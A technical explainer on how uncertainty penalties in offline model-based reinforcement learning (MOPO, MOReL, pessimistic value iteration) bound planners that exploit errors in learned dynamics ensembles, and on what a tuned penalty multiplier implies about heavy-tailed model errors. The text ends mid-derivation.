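# What uncertainty penalties assume about model error when a planner optimizes against a learned ensemble

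## Planning inside a model learned from fixed data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical reward which actions to take in which situations, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no further interaction with the environment. This suits fields where trials are expensive or dangerous, such as driving and health care.

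Model-based offline methods use the dataset to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and then search for good behaviour inside that model instead of in the world. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) and the concurrent method MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues) showed that this can compete with methods that don't use a model. Both penalise predicted outcomes where an uncertainty estimate suggests that the model may be wrong. The penalty helps only to the extent that the estimate tracks the model's actual error.

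### States, policies and return

Researchers state the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state lists joint angles and speeds, the action sets the torques at the joints, and the reward is mostly forward speed.

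A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its discounted return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with every later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted sum of 100. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

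### Behaviour data and the D4RL benchmark

An offline dataset consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from one or more behaviour policies. The term behaviour data covers both the dataset and the distribution of states and actions behind it. The behaviour policies can be poor without that by itself preventing learning, but an offline learner cannot correct its mistakes by trying actions. An online learner that overrates an action will eventually try it, receive a poor reward and revise the estimate, whereas an offline learner keeps the mistake. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which leading algorithms produced diverging value estimates when trained only on an expert's recorded trajectories.

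D4RL is the standard benchmark for offline methods. Work on model-based methods relies on three of its tasks, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which a simple body must move forward in a simulation run by the physics engine MuJoCo. Each task has several datasets. The "random" dataset is a million steps from an untrained policy, and "medium" is a million steps from a half-trained one. "Medium-replay" is all the data collected in training the policy to the medium level, only about 100,000 to 200,000 steps. "Medium-expert" is half expert data and half worse data.

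To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues convert returns into a normalized score:

100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100; for these three tasks the expert is an agent that learned online with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the returns as undiscounted averages over episodes and lists reference returns for HalfCheetah of −280.18 (random) and 12,135.0 (expert). MOPO's score of 42.3 on the medium HalfCheetah data therefore corresponds to a return of about 4,970. Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. In the results of Yu and colleagues, soft actor-critic without new interaction got −4.3 on medium HalfCheetah, and plain imitation of the data reached 111.9 on medium-expert Hopper.

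The score measures how well the final policy performs in the true simulator, not how wrong the model was in places the policy avoided. Fu and colleagues warn that earlier work chose its settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a user with only a dataset could not do, and that those settings matter a lot. They therefore set aside some tasks for tuning and keep others for the final evaluation.

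### The dynamics model and its rollouts

Training a dynamics model is ordinary supervised learning. Every transition in the dataset supplies an input (s, a) and a target (s′, r), though many implementations predict the change in state instead of the new state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a rollout, an imagined trajectory. MOPO starts short rollouts from states in the dataset and trains its policy on a mixture of real and imagined transitions. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, instead replan at every step by sampling many action sequences, scoring each one in the model and carrying out the first action of the best. This difference is mostly a detail for the question of model error, so "planner" and "optimizer" here both mean any procedure that picks behaviour by its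 predicted return.

When a learned model predicts from its own earlier predictions, its errors feed back too. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the dynamics model of the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, and trained it in two ways. One version used teacher forcing, always predicting from the true recorded state, and the other followed the published recipe, training on its own 8-step rollouts. The teacher-forced model's error was 0.90 times the other's at one step, 2.0 times at 100 steps (two seconds of walking) and 5.0 times at 368 steps. A small one-step error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate on the trajectories on which a policy will train.

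### Training an ensemble of probabilistic networks

Most later methods take their recipe from Chua and colleagues. Each network is probabilistic: for every quantity it predicts, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². If y is the value that the data record, the training loss for that quantity is

(μ − y)² / σ² + log σ²

A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second. For a given spread of errors, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to output a larger variance where outcomes are more scattered.

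The predicted standard deviation depends on the exact training loss. Singh found that the Robotic World Model's released code instead minimizes the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. The expected value of this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 for any data. In the released model, each network's own standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than its error one step ahead.

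An ensemble consists of several such networks; Chua and colleagues use five. Each starts from its own random weights and trains on its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original and equal to it in size. Each resample misses about 37% of the original transitions and repeats others. The networks should still converge on the answer where the data determine it, but they can disagree elsewhere. The spread of their predictions is the ensemble disagreement.

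Practice has moved away from the recipe. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) describe the usual approach as training seven networks from different initial weights and keeping the five that perform best on validation data. They could find no stated reason for this convention. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt walking policies for a two-legged robot, using several output heads on one shared network and training the heads on resampled batches. This takes less computation, but the members share most of that computation and so can differ less.

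### Randomness and lack of data

The two outputs of an ensemble correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the transition rule, and it would vanish with infinite data. Each network's σ² is meant for the aleatoric kind, and disagreement between the means for the epistemic kind. A standard formula, which Lu and colleagues include in their comparison of penalties, adds them up:

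total variance = average of the networks' σ² + variance of the networks' μ

Methods differ in which part they use. MOPO builds its penalty from the σ outputs and MOReL from the differences between the means.

Chua and colleagues illustrate the division with a toy problem. They fit networks to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, sampled on either side of zero with a gap between. The networks agree where there are points and tend to separate where there are none. This separation is not guaranteed, because no term in the loss rewards disagreement away from the data. It happens because differently trained networks usually extrapolate differently. The σ² output is less reliable. Chua and colleagues report that outside the training data it can take any value, and that in practice it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded, so they clamp it to the range found in training.

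### Model exploitation

Suppose a simulated walker earns reward equal to its forward speed. In the behaviour data it walks upright at about 1 metre per second, and the model predicts this well. A steep forward lean occurs in one transition out of 10,000, always while the walker happens to be speeding up, so the model extrapolates that more lean produces more speed. It predicts 3 metres per second for a gait that holds the lean, but in the true physics the walker falls over within half a second.

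An error of 2 metres per second in one transition out of 10,000 adds 0.0002 to the average error on the data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it. But an optimizer that ranks gaits by predicted speed puts the leaning gait first, and the resulting policy spends all its time in a posture that the data hardly contain. Model exploitation is this tendency to choose plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. The optimizer doesn't need to search for errors, since an error in a plan's favour raises its predicted return just as real merit does. Lu and colleagues measure this by calling a policy exploitative when the model significantly overestimates its return.

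This problem has been known for years. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes policies that reached a perfect score in a learned environment most of the time but did worse than random behaviour in the real one. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a policy that moved a robot hand into a lifting pose, after which the box teleported into its grasp in the learned model. The remedy was to run the policy on the real robot, record what happened and retrain the model on the recordings, which offline reinforcement learning does not allow.

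Singh's audit found a failure similar to the leaning walker. The released recording has 10,000 rows of good walking and no falls. Policies trained in three simulators built from it had higher imagined returns (3.79 to 5.13) than a policy from the original released model (2.07), and at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall. When Singh tested these policies in a separate physics engine, they fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy from the released model fell in 10%. The evidence comes from one independent researcher, one robot and no hardware, but the mechanism is simple, since a model trained without falls has no data from which to predict one. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that recordings of a single policy cover such a narrow region that the model makes plausible but wrong predictions outside it, so they collect data from several policies of differing quality.

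Planners tend to exploit model errors, but how strongly they do so varies with the set-up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task where a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright, and finds only small differences over three training runs. This is probably because the planner uses a short prediction horizon and replans at every step, both of which limit how much an error can distort a plan.

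An uncertainty penalty subtracts λu(s, a) from each predicted reward, where λ is a multiplier and u(s, a) is an uncertainty estimate, often the ensemble disagreement at that state and action. The planner then prefers a more uncertain plan only if its predicted reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than the difference in penalties.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found that planners often overestimated their reward when they used learned models, but not when they used the true model. It concluded that ensembles were not sufficient to prevent planners from exploiting model errors. Singh also rebuilt the robot simulator on the same fall-free data, with five heads and a disagreement penalty. One of the two resulting policies stood still and the other fell in every episode. This is limited evidence, because there were only two policies and the recording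 was tiny. The audit's measurements of the released five-head model are stronger evidence. At 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal estimate.

An uncertainty estimate that ranks errors well but has the wrong scale may still be enough if a larger λ can make up the difference. The walker is a case where it cannot easily do so. Suppose five networks predict 2.9, 2.95, 3.0, 3.05 and 3.1 metres per second for the leaning gait, a standard deviation of about 0.07. For the upright gait at 1 metre per second to win, λ would have to be above 28, even if the upright gait carried no penalty. With a λ of 2 or 3, the leaning gait still scores well above the upright one, and the networks' agreement gives no sign that it ends in a fall. One such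 error is enough to mislead the optimizer, so the penalty's reliability depends on how large the error can be where the penalty is small, which the behaviour data barely constrain.

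## What the safety guarantee requires of the penalty

The optimizer picks the leaning walker because its penalty is small compared with its error. Yu and colleagues prove that this cannot reduce the return by much if the uncertainty estimate meets a certain condition. Their proof uses this condition in two steps, only one of which concerns the policy that the optimizer picks.

### From model error to overstated return

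Let η(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π in the true environment, and η̂(π) its return in the learned model. Both use the same reward function r, though a learned reward can be treated as an extra component of the next state. Write Ê_π[f] for the expected discounted sum of f(s, a) along rollouts of π in the learned model, so that η̂(π) = Ê_π[r]. The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ).

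Let V_π(s) be the return that π would collect in the true environment from state s onwards. The gap term compares the learned transition rule T̂ with the true rule T at one state and action:

G_π(s, a) = (average of V_π(s′) when s′ comes from T̂) − (average of V_π(s′) when s′ comes from T)

G measures a prediction error by how much it changes future return. Suppose the model predicts a slight tilt from which the walker recovers, a state worth 80 in future reward, while the real walker tilts too far to recover, a state worth 5. Then G is 75, even if the two postures differ by only a few degrees.

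The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, adds these gaps up:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Ê_π[G_π(s, a)]

To prove the lemma, let W_j be the expected return when the learned model supplies the first j transitions and the true environment supplies the rest. W₀ is the true return η(π), and W_j approaches η̂(π) as j grows. The rollouts for W_j and W_{j+1} have the same distribution up to the pair (s_j, a_j). The next state is drawn from T for W_j and from T̂ for W_{j+1}, and both rollouts then continue in the true environment. W_{j+1} − W_j is therefore γ^{j+1} times the average of G at (s_j, a_j), and summing these differences over all j gives the lemma.

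The lemma is an exact equation that averages the gaps over the states the policy visits inside the learned model, including states the real system might never reach.

### The admissible error estimator

Nobody can compute G offline, because it depends on the true transition rule and the true value function. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound of the form

|G_π(s, a)| ≤ c · d(T̂(s, a), T(s, a))

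where d is a distance between the two next-state distributions and c limits how strongly the value function can react to it. They give three versions. If d is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, then c is r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward. If d is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, then c is the Lipschitz constant L of the value function, the most that value can change per unit of distance between states. The third uses a kernel-based distance. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because bounded rewards are a mild assumption, whereas a learner can't usually verify L.

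(With total variation defined this way, c = r_max/(1 − γ) is correct for rewards between 0 and r_max. For rewards between −r_max and r_max it has to double.)

Assumption 4.3 of the paper then introduces the uncertainty estimate. A function u(s, a) is an admissible error estimator if

d(T̂(s, a), T(s, a)) ≤ u(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

In the theory, the penalty's multiplier λ equals γc. Let ε(π) = Ê_π[u] be the total uncertainty along the model rollouts of policy π, and let η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε(π) be the policy's penalized return. At each state and action, γG ≤ γ|G| ≤ γc·d ≤ λu, so by the lemma, η(π) ≥ η̃(π) for every policy, which means the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return.

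### The theorem and where its proof uses the bound

Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes η̃. Theorem 4.4 compares it with any other policy π:

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

So π̂ is nearly as good as any policy whose rollouts stay where the uncertainty is low. If π is the behaviour policy, ε(π) should be small, and π̂ should do at least about as well as the policy that produced the data. The proof has four steps:

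| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) | The penalty covers the model's optimism along the rollouts of π̂ |
| η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) | π̂ maximizes η̃ |
| η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε(π) | Definition of η̃ |
| η̂(π) − λε(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π) | The penalty covers the model's pessimism along the rollouts of π |

The proof uses the bound at the optimized policy π̂ only to show that η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂). If the bound fails there, the optimizer may have picked π̂ because of the model's errors, and the theorem no longer limits how bad π̂ can be. The bound at the comparison policy is needed only in the final step. If it fails there, the model underrates a good policy, and the guarantee relative to that policy is weaker than it should be.

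Neither step needs the full strength of Assumption 4.3. Concerning π̂, the proof needs only

γ Ê_π̂[G] ≤ λ Ê_π̂[u]

which is an average over the optimized policy's own rollouts in the model. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel, and a generous penalty in one place may pay for a shortfall in another.

A penalty that exceeds the model error only on average over the behaviour data is not enough for the guarantee. Suppose the penalty λu is 0.05 at every state and action, and the error γG is 2 in the leaning posture, which accounts for one in 10,000 transitions in the data, and 0.01 everywhere else. The average error on the data is then about 0.0102, and the average penalty is almost five times as large. But a policy that holds the lean has an error of 2 at every step against the same penalty of 0.05, so its penalized return over a discounted rollout is too high by 195. A bound on the average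 error over the data applies to another policy only after it is multiplied by the largest factor by which that policy visits any posture more often than the data do, which here is 10,000.

The weaker condition is also hard to ensure in advance, because the user has to fix u before the optimization and π̂ depends on u. Guaranteeing the inequality for π̂ would require it to hold for every policy that the optimizer might return, and some of those policies spend nearly all their time in one small region. For such policies, a condition on the average over their own rollouts is hardly easier to satisfy than a bound at each point.

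Even a valid bound can be too loose to help. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, measuring model error by total variation gives λ = 99. If u is 0.01 everywhere, ε is 1 for every policy and the theorem allows a loss of 198, although returns can only range from 0 to 100. The average u has to be below about 0.005 for the theorem to exclude any possible loss. In a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, the total-variation version gives no useful guarantee. A network that predicts a normal distribution is at total variation 1 from a single exact outcome, however close its mean, so an admissible u would have to equal 1 at every state and action.

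### MOReL's halting state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sorts state-action pairs into two classes instead of giving each pair its own penalty. Its detector labels a pair (s, a) "known" if the model's total-variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. In the pessimistic version of the model, known pairs keep their predicted transitions and ordinary rewards. Any unknown pair leads with certainty to an added state, HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step. The theorem sets κ to R_max, the largest possible reward magnitude, so that halting is as bad as the worst possible future.

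If the model also gets the starting states right, the main inequality is

return in the pessimistic model ≤ true return + 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

The proof compares both returns with a third process, which follows the true dynamics on known pairs and halts on unknown ones. On known pairs, the learned and true transitions can be matched so that they differ with probability at most α per step. The probability that the two trajectories have diverged after t steps is then at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is at most αt. Summing the resulting reward differences gives the error term. Replacing the true future of an unknown pair with HALT cannot raise the return, because true rewards are never below −R_max per step. For R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the error term is 19,800α, so when returns lie between −100 and 100, α must be below about 0.01 for the inequality to give a nontrivial bound.

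The proof fails if the detector labels a bad pair as known. At that pair the learned and true transitions may differ with probability 1, and the estimated return can be wrong by almost its whole range. If a policy reaches such a pair after 10 steps, the overestimate can be as large as 0.99¹¹ × 200, or about 179. Labeling a good pair as unknown does much less harm. It lowers the estimate only for policies that reach the pair, and it weakens the guarantee for π̂ only if the best policy is one of them.

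MOReL's detector is in effect an admissible error estimator with two values, α on known pairs and 1, the largest possible total variation distance, on unknown ones. The size of the error in the unknown region doesn't matter, because the halting state already imposes the worst case. The guarantee does require the error to be at most α on every known pair, and a single larger error that the detector misses breaks it.

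Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without ending the rollout. Some later methods cut the rollout short instead. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this amounts to planning with a halting state that gives zero reward. This is pessimistic when rewards are mostly positive, as in the walking tasks, but halting would be attractive in a task where every step has a negative reward.

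### A bound that holds with high probability

Neither proof shows how to obtain a bound that holds at every state and action. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive one for a restricted class of problems. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last of H steps. At each step h, it estimates the value of every action from the data (the expected reward plus the estimated value of the next state), subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a), and chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

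The penalty Γ is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random draw of the dataset, the estimate differs from the exact calculation by at most Γ_h(s, a) at every state, action and step at once. With ξ = 0.05, the penalty may be too small somewhere for about one dataset in twenty, but it must be large enough everywhere for the rest. This requirement is much stronger than covering the error at 95% of the states and actions in each dataset.

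When the quantifier holds, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

2 × (expected sum of Γ_h over the steps of the best policy)

As in MOPO's theorem, uncertainty counts only along the comparison policy's path, and the factor of 2 arises for the same reason. Here, however, the best policy follows its path in the true environment, whereas MOPO's ε(π) sums u over rollouts in the model.

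Jin and colleagues also split a learned policy's shortfall into the estimation error along its own path, the estimation error along the best policy's path, and an optimization error, which is zero or negative when the algorithm always takes the action it rates highest. Unbiased errors along the learned policy's path would average out if the policy didn't depend on the data, but it does, since the algorithm chooses actions partly because their estimates came out high. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, and a valid quantifier removes its contribution to the shortfall.

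Their worked case is the linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector φ(s, a) of d features. The penalty is

Γ_h(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a))

where Λ_h adds up φφᵀ over the data for step h, plus the identity matrix. The square root is small where the data contain many feature vectors in similar directions and large where they contain few. Linearity is what makes a bound at every state possible. The error at an unvisited state depends on the same d unknown weights as the error at visited ones, so the data constrain both. A neural network trained on the same data has no known features that would tie the two together.

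The multiplier β is c·dH√log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded trajectories and c is a constant the theorem leaves unspecified. With d = 10, H = 100, K = 10,000 and ξ = 0.05, β is about 4,450c. Raising the confidence by lowering ξ to 0.0005 increases β by only about 11%, because rewards and values are bounded, which keeps the relevant averages from having heavy tails.

When there are few enough states and actions to count visits to each state-action pair, the penalty depends on the count n. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two forms. The Hoeffding form is proportional to H/√n. The Bernstein form replaces H with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value, which is never much larger than H and often far smaller. Kidambi and colleagues also derive α from visit counts in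 their proof that MOReL improves on the behaviour policy. With continuous states, the same pair almost never occurs twice, so the penalty cannot be based on such counts.

The general theorems assume that u, α or Γ is large enough wherever it matters. If it is, they hold for any distribution of model errors, which need not be normal, independent or light-tailed. The error distribution matters only when someone has to construct such a u without knowing the true dynamics.

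### What implementations compute

The version of MOPO that Yu and colleagues run uses

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

where σᵢ is the vector of standard deviations that network i predicts for the components of the next state and the reward, and ‖·‖ is the root of the sum of squares. This is not ensemble disagreement. If five networks predicted five very different next states, each with a small σ, the penalty would be small. If they agreed perfectly about a noisy transition, it would be large. In a deterministic simulator there is no noise to estimate, so σ mostly reflects how badly each network fits the training data.

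Yu and colleagues write that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to perform well in practice, and they consider designing one with strong guarantees beyond the scope of their work. They also test a version based on disagreement, the largest distance between any network's mean prediction μᵢ and the average of the means, μ̄. Other parts of the implementation depart from the theorem too, since rollouts on D4RL last only one or five steps and an approximate algorithm searches for the maximizer.

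MOReL's implementation does use disagreement. It trains four networks and computes

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

the largest distance between any two predictions. A pair is unknown if disc exceeds a threshold. To set it, Kidambi and colleagues compute disc for every pair in the dataset, take the mean m and the standard deviation s_d of these values, and use m + b·s_d. They tune b in steps of 5 between 0 and the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset. At that upper end every pair in the dataset counts as known. The rollout stops when it crosses the threshold and receives the lowest reward in the dataset minus an offset, which they choose from 30, 50, 100 and 200.

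This rule never uses the model's error. It compares disagreement at a new point with disagreement on the data, so the threshold does not correspond to a particular α that the user could put into the theorem. Kidambi and colleagues test the threshold on Hopper, this time with no penalty beyond ending the rollout. With the threshold at a tenth of the largest disagreement in the data, the policy's return was 1,315 in the pessimistic model and 2,082 in the true simulator. With the threshold at the largest disagreement, the returns were 3,543 and 3,596. At five times that value they were 3,246 and 3,028, so the model's return was no longer a lower bound. Without any threshold, the model predicted 3,656 and the simulator returned 2,810. The lower bound therefore held over a wide range of thresholds, but the test covered one task, where the simulator was available to check it.

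Lu and colleagues compare these penalties with the ensemble standard deviation, which is the square root of the total variance from the previous section. They also include two less common measures, the variance of the log-likelihoods that the networks assign to a sampled next state and a divergence between one network's predicted distribution and that of the rest.

The four main penalty formulas give different numbers for the leaning walker's five predictions from the previous section. The table assumes that each network also predicts a σ of 0.05. The last column shows how large λ must be for the planner to prefer the upright gait, which has no penalty.

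| Penalty | Formula | Value for the leaning gait | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖ | 0.05 | 40 |
| Largest distance from the ensemble mean (MOPO variant) | maxᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖ | 0.10 | 20 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | 0.20 | 10 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √(mean of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ) | 0.087 | 23 |

The same λ therefore gives penalties of different strengths under different formulas, and even under one formula when the number of networks changes. A maximum over ensemble members tends to grow with the number of members. For normally distributed predictions of a single quantity, the expected largest pairwise difference is about 2.1 standard deviations with four networks and 3.1 with ten, even though the models are no less accurate. Lu and colleagues find the same instability in practice, while the ensemble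 standard deviation changes much less.

### Why the theoretical and the tuned λ differ

The λ of 99 from the total-variation version can't be compared directly with the values that Yu and colleagues use on D4RL, because the two penalties have different units. Their values run from 0.5 to 5 and equal 1 on eight of the twelve datasets. (Lu and colleagues, who also tune the type of penalty and the number of networks, end up with values from 0.21 to 39.08.) Total variation is a difference in probability and never exceeds 1, so 99 is the largest possible penalty, applied when a prediction is certainly wrong. The implemented u is a length in the units of the state variables, such as joint angles and speeds, and λ converts that length into reward.

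The Wasserstein version of the theory has comparable units, and there λ = γL. It still assumes that u is at least as large as the error. Suppose instead that the error is at most k times the heuristic u at every state and action. Then k·u is admissible, and the theoretical multiplier on u becomes

λ = γLk

A tuned λ thus both converts a state error into lost return and corrects the scale of the heuristic u. Yu and colleagues describe this correction when they advise a larger λ if u underestimates the true error and a smaller one if u overestimates it.

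For λ = 5 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee requires Lk to be at most about 5. A walker that receives a reward of 1 per step has a discounted return of 100 if it stays upright and close to 0 if it falls. If a 0.1-radian difference in tilt determines whether it falls, L is at least 1,000, so k can be at most about 0.005. The heuristic would then have to be at least about 200 times the true error at every state and action. An offline learner cannot measure L or k away from its data, so implementations tune λ as a hyperparameter.

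## The error distribution implied by a multiplier on disagreement

A user can tune λ without estimating how large the model's errors can be, but the tuned value still implies an assumption about their size. With λ fixed, the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error at some states and actions and too small at others. The share it covers depends on how the errors are distributed relative to the uncertainty estimate.

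### The error ratio

Let e(s, a) = γG_π(s, a) be the amount by which the model overstates future return at one state and action, in units of reward. The error ratio is

R(s, a) = e(s, a) / u(s, a)

The penalty λu covers the error when the error ratio R is at most λ. Coverage is the probability of this under a given distribution of states and actions, so λ is a quantile of R. To cover 99.9% of points, λ has to be the 99.9th percentile of R. The pointwise condition of Yu and colleagues is stricter, because it requires λ to be at least as large as R everywhere. For the leaning gait, R is about 28.

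Tuning λ can correct a u that is too small by the same factor everywhere. It works poorly when u is about right at most points and far too small at a few, because the same λ applies to all of them. Suppose the networks' predictions for the upright gait have a standard deviation of 0.02. The upright gait then beats the leaning one only if λ exceeds about 39, and at that setting the penalty removes 0.79 of the upright gait's reward of 1. A user who tunes λ on ordinary gaits would never choose such a value. Whether a single λ works therefore depends on the tail of the error ratio, meaning how often R is many times larger than usual.

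### How often an error exceeds k standard deviations

To isolate the effect of the tail, we can assume that the uncertainty estimate is otherwise accurate, so that among all points with a given u, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of exactly u. Then λ is a number of standard deviations, and the uncovered share is the probability that a standardized error X exceeds λ.

For normal errors this probability is in any statistical table. The normal distribution is the model case of a sub-Gaussian one, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential, and a convenient example is Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. It is bell-shaped, but far from the centre the probability of exceeding k falls only as 1/k³. Its variance is 3, so dividing by √3 gives a variable with variance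 1, for which

P(X > k) = 1/2 − (1/π) · (arctan k + k/(1 + k²))

Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean and variance of the distribution. For X with mean 0 and variance 1, it gives P(X ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²) for any k > 0. This holds because, for any b > 0, X ≥ k implies (X + b)² ≥ (k + b)², which by Markov's inequality has probability at most (1 + b²)/(k + b)². This bound is smallest at b = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). No better general bound exists, because a variable that equals k with probability 1/(1 + k²) and −1/k otherwise has mean 0 and variance 1 and reaches the bound.

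| Standard deviations k | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, variance 1 | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 1.6 in 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 2.1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |

Up to about 2.1 standard deviations, the Student t has a thinner tail than the normal distribution. Checking on held-out data that errors stay within one or two standard deviations about as often as a normal distribution predicts therefore reveals little about λ = 5, where the two tail probabilities differ by a factor of more than 5,000. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is an example of the many distributions that would pass the same check, and nobody has shown that model errors follow it.

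The two distributions also differ in how far errors exceed the penalty when it is too small. Normal errors that exceed 3 standard deviations do so by 0.28 standard deviations on average, and those that exceed 5 do so by 0.19. For the t distribution, the average excess is 1.6 standard deviations at k = 3 and 2.6 at k = 5. Raising λ makes errors that exceed the penalty rarer under both distributions, but it increases their average excess under the t distribution.

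In the worst case of Cantelli's inequality, the error is small and in the safe direction nearly everywhere, but very large in the unsafe direction at a few points. The leaning gait looks a lot like this. The standard deviation can be exactly right even if the error is 100 standard deviations in one transition out of 10,000.

Yu and colleagues' tuned values of λ also imply something about the tail, but the table can't be applied to them directly because the conversion from state units into reward is unknown.

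### The largest of many errors

If a single error exceeds some level with probability 1/n, about one of n independent errors will exceed it, so the largest is typically near that level. The normal tail falls roughly as e^(−k²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives k ≈ √(2 ln n). A power-law tail falls as C/k^α for some constants C and α (this α is a tail exponent, unrelated to MOReL's error bound). Setting that equal to 1/n gives k = (Cn)^(1/α), so the largest error grows as n^(1/α). The rescaled t distribution has α = 3 and C = 2/(3π) ≈ 0.21.

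| Number of independent errors n | 1/n quantile, normal | 1/n quantile, rescaled t | Cantelli's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 600 | 32,000 |

(The formula √(2 ln n) gives 5.3 for a million, somewhat above the exact 4.8, because it ignores a slowly varying factor in the normal tail.)

Each thousandfold increase in n raises the largest error by between 1 and 2 standard deviations under the normal law and multiplies it by ten under the t. A D4RL "medium" dataset has a million transitions, so covering the worst of a million independent errors would require a λ of about 5 under the normal law or about 60 under the t. Errors at neighbouring states resemble each other, so the number of effectively independent errors may be far smaller. If it is 1,000, the required λ drops from 4.8 to 3.1 under the normal law and from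 60 to 5.9 under the t.

If errors are normal, a user needs only a rough idea of n, because a λ of about 6 is enough for almost any amount of search, at least if the optimizer's points are ordinary draws from the distribution. An optimizer that favours overestimates does not draw points this way. Under a power law, no single λ is enough for almost any amount of search. Longer searches, larger action spaces and more flexible policies all raise n, so a λ that was adequate before may no longer be.

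### Why a small ensemble gives a heavy-tailed ratio

So far u has been the true standard deviation. In practice the user estimates it from a handful of networks, which makes the error ratio heavy-tailed even if the underlying distributions are normal.

Suppose that N networks make predictions μ₁, …, μ_N of a single quantity at some point, and that these are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. Suppose also that the true value y is one more independent draw from the same distribution. This is a generous assumption, since it excludes any error that all the networks share. The user predicts the average μ̄ and measures disagreement by the sample standard deviation s, where

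s² = Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)² / (N − 1)

The difference μ̄ − y is normal with mean 0 and variance τ² + τ²/N, because y contributes τ² and the average contributes τ²/N. For normal draws, s is independent of μ̄, and (N − 1)s²/τ² has a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. A standard normal variable divided by the root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom is, by definition, a Student t. Hence

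(μ̄ − y) / s = √(1 + 1/N) · t_{N−1}

This is the standard prediction interval for one more draw from a normal population. The unknown τ cancels out, and the error ratio has a slightly widened t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom.

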